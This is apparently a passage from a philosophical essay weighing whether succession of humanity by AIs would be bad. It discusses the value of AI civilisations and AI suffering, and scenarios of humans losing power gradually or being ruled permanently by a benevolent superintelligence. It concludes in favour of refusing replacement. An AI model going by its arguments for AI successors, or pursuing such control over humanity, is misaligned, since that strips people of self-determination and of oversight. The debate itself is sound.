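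In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one reader imagined a future woman who knows an AI more compassionate, poetic and wise than she is. She might prefer it to any child she could have, and let it carry on in her place. Another reader felt no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since neither was likely to share his values. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks succession by AI is obviously terrible and succession by remote descendants is obviously fine. Both will be very different from us, and shared ancestry does not seem important enough to justify such different reactions.

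We should also distinguish a world of flourishing AIs from a dead planet. *The standard case for delaying AI* points out that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end any hope of a future civilisation, whereas AIs could build one across the galaxies without us. If those AIs had rich and happy lives, their future would have great value, and anyone who denied this only because the AIs were not human would need to explain why being human matters so much.

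Human control could also do terrible harm. If AIs can suffer, keeping billions of them as tools might be a worse crime than any in history. People have often been sure of moral beliefs that later generations found appalling. A Forethought article argues that AIs which reflect on ethics and revise their judgements may make much better decisions than we do, and it warns against AIs that permanently lock in the moral beliefs of people living now. This argument supports handing many decisions to AIs, but it doesn't require humans to disappear.

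Voluntary succession holds up fairly well against criticism of the fourth premise, because nobody loses a life they wanted to keep. But it probably would not lead to replacement. Some people would still want children, and their children would often want children too. Unless someone stopped them from having children, humans would continue to live alongside AIs.

### The strongest case for refusing

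Bernard Williams considered a situation very like Tsiolkovsky's in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). Wise and benevolent aliens study humanity and conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that humans would not need to find a mistake in the aliens' reasoning before resisting. The appropriate question would be, "Which side are you on?" In his view, there is no scale of importance independent of us on which humans could rank too low. People value things from their own point of view, and loyalty to the beings they live among is no more confused than loyalty to a friend.

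Williams's defense of resistance is convincing, because someone whom a stronger being wants to kill may defend herself without first proving that she is more valuable. However, people have often used loyalty to their nation to excuse cruelty to outsiders, and loyalty to humanity could be used the same way. That loyalty gives humans a reason to protect themselves, but it does not justify mistreating AIs that can suffer.

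*Alignment and succession* recommends a similar "territoriality", in which people may keep their part of the universe and have their own goals without justifying them to anyone. A reader objected that AIs could be territorial too and claim everything for themselves. The answer is that a right to keep what one has is different from a right to take what belongs to others. This doesn't address another danger the same reader noted, that humans might gradually lose power through ordinary trade without anyone violating their property rights.

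Losing control to AI could be bad even if nobody died. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence, benevolent if all went well, to rule over humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave little room for human self-determination. Fedorov wrote that people "are still minors" and that coming of age would bring immortality. If an AI looked after everyone forever, people might become immortal but would never come of age in Fedorov's sense.

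The best reason to refuse is that replacing humanity would be an irreversible choice, made for people who have not agreed to it and without a reliable way to tell whether the successors feel anything. This holds even if humans are not the most valuable beings possible. If the successors do feel, humans could probably share the universe with them, since the Earth is a very small part of it. Making room for them without disappearing might lose a little of the value that successionists hope for, but people could still change their minds later.
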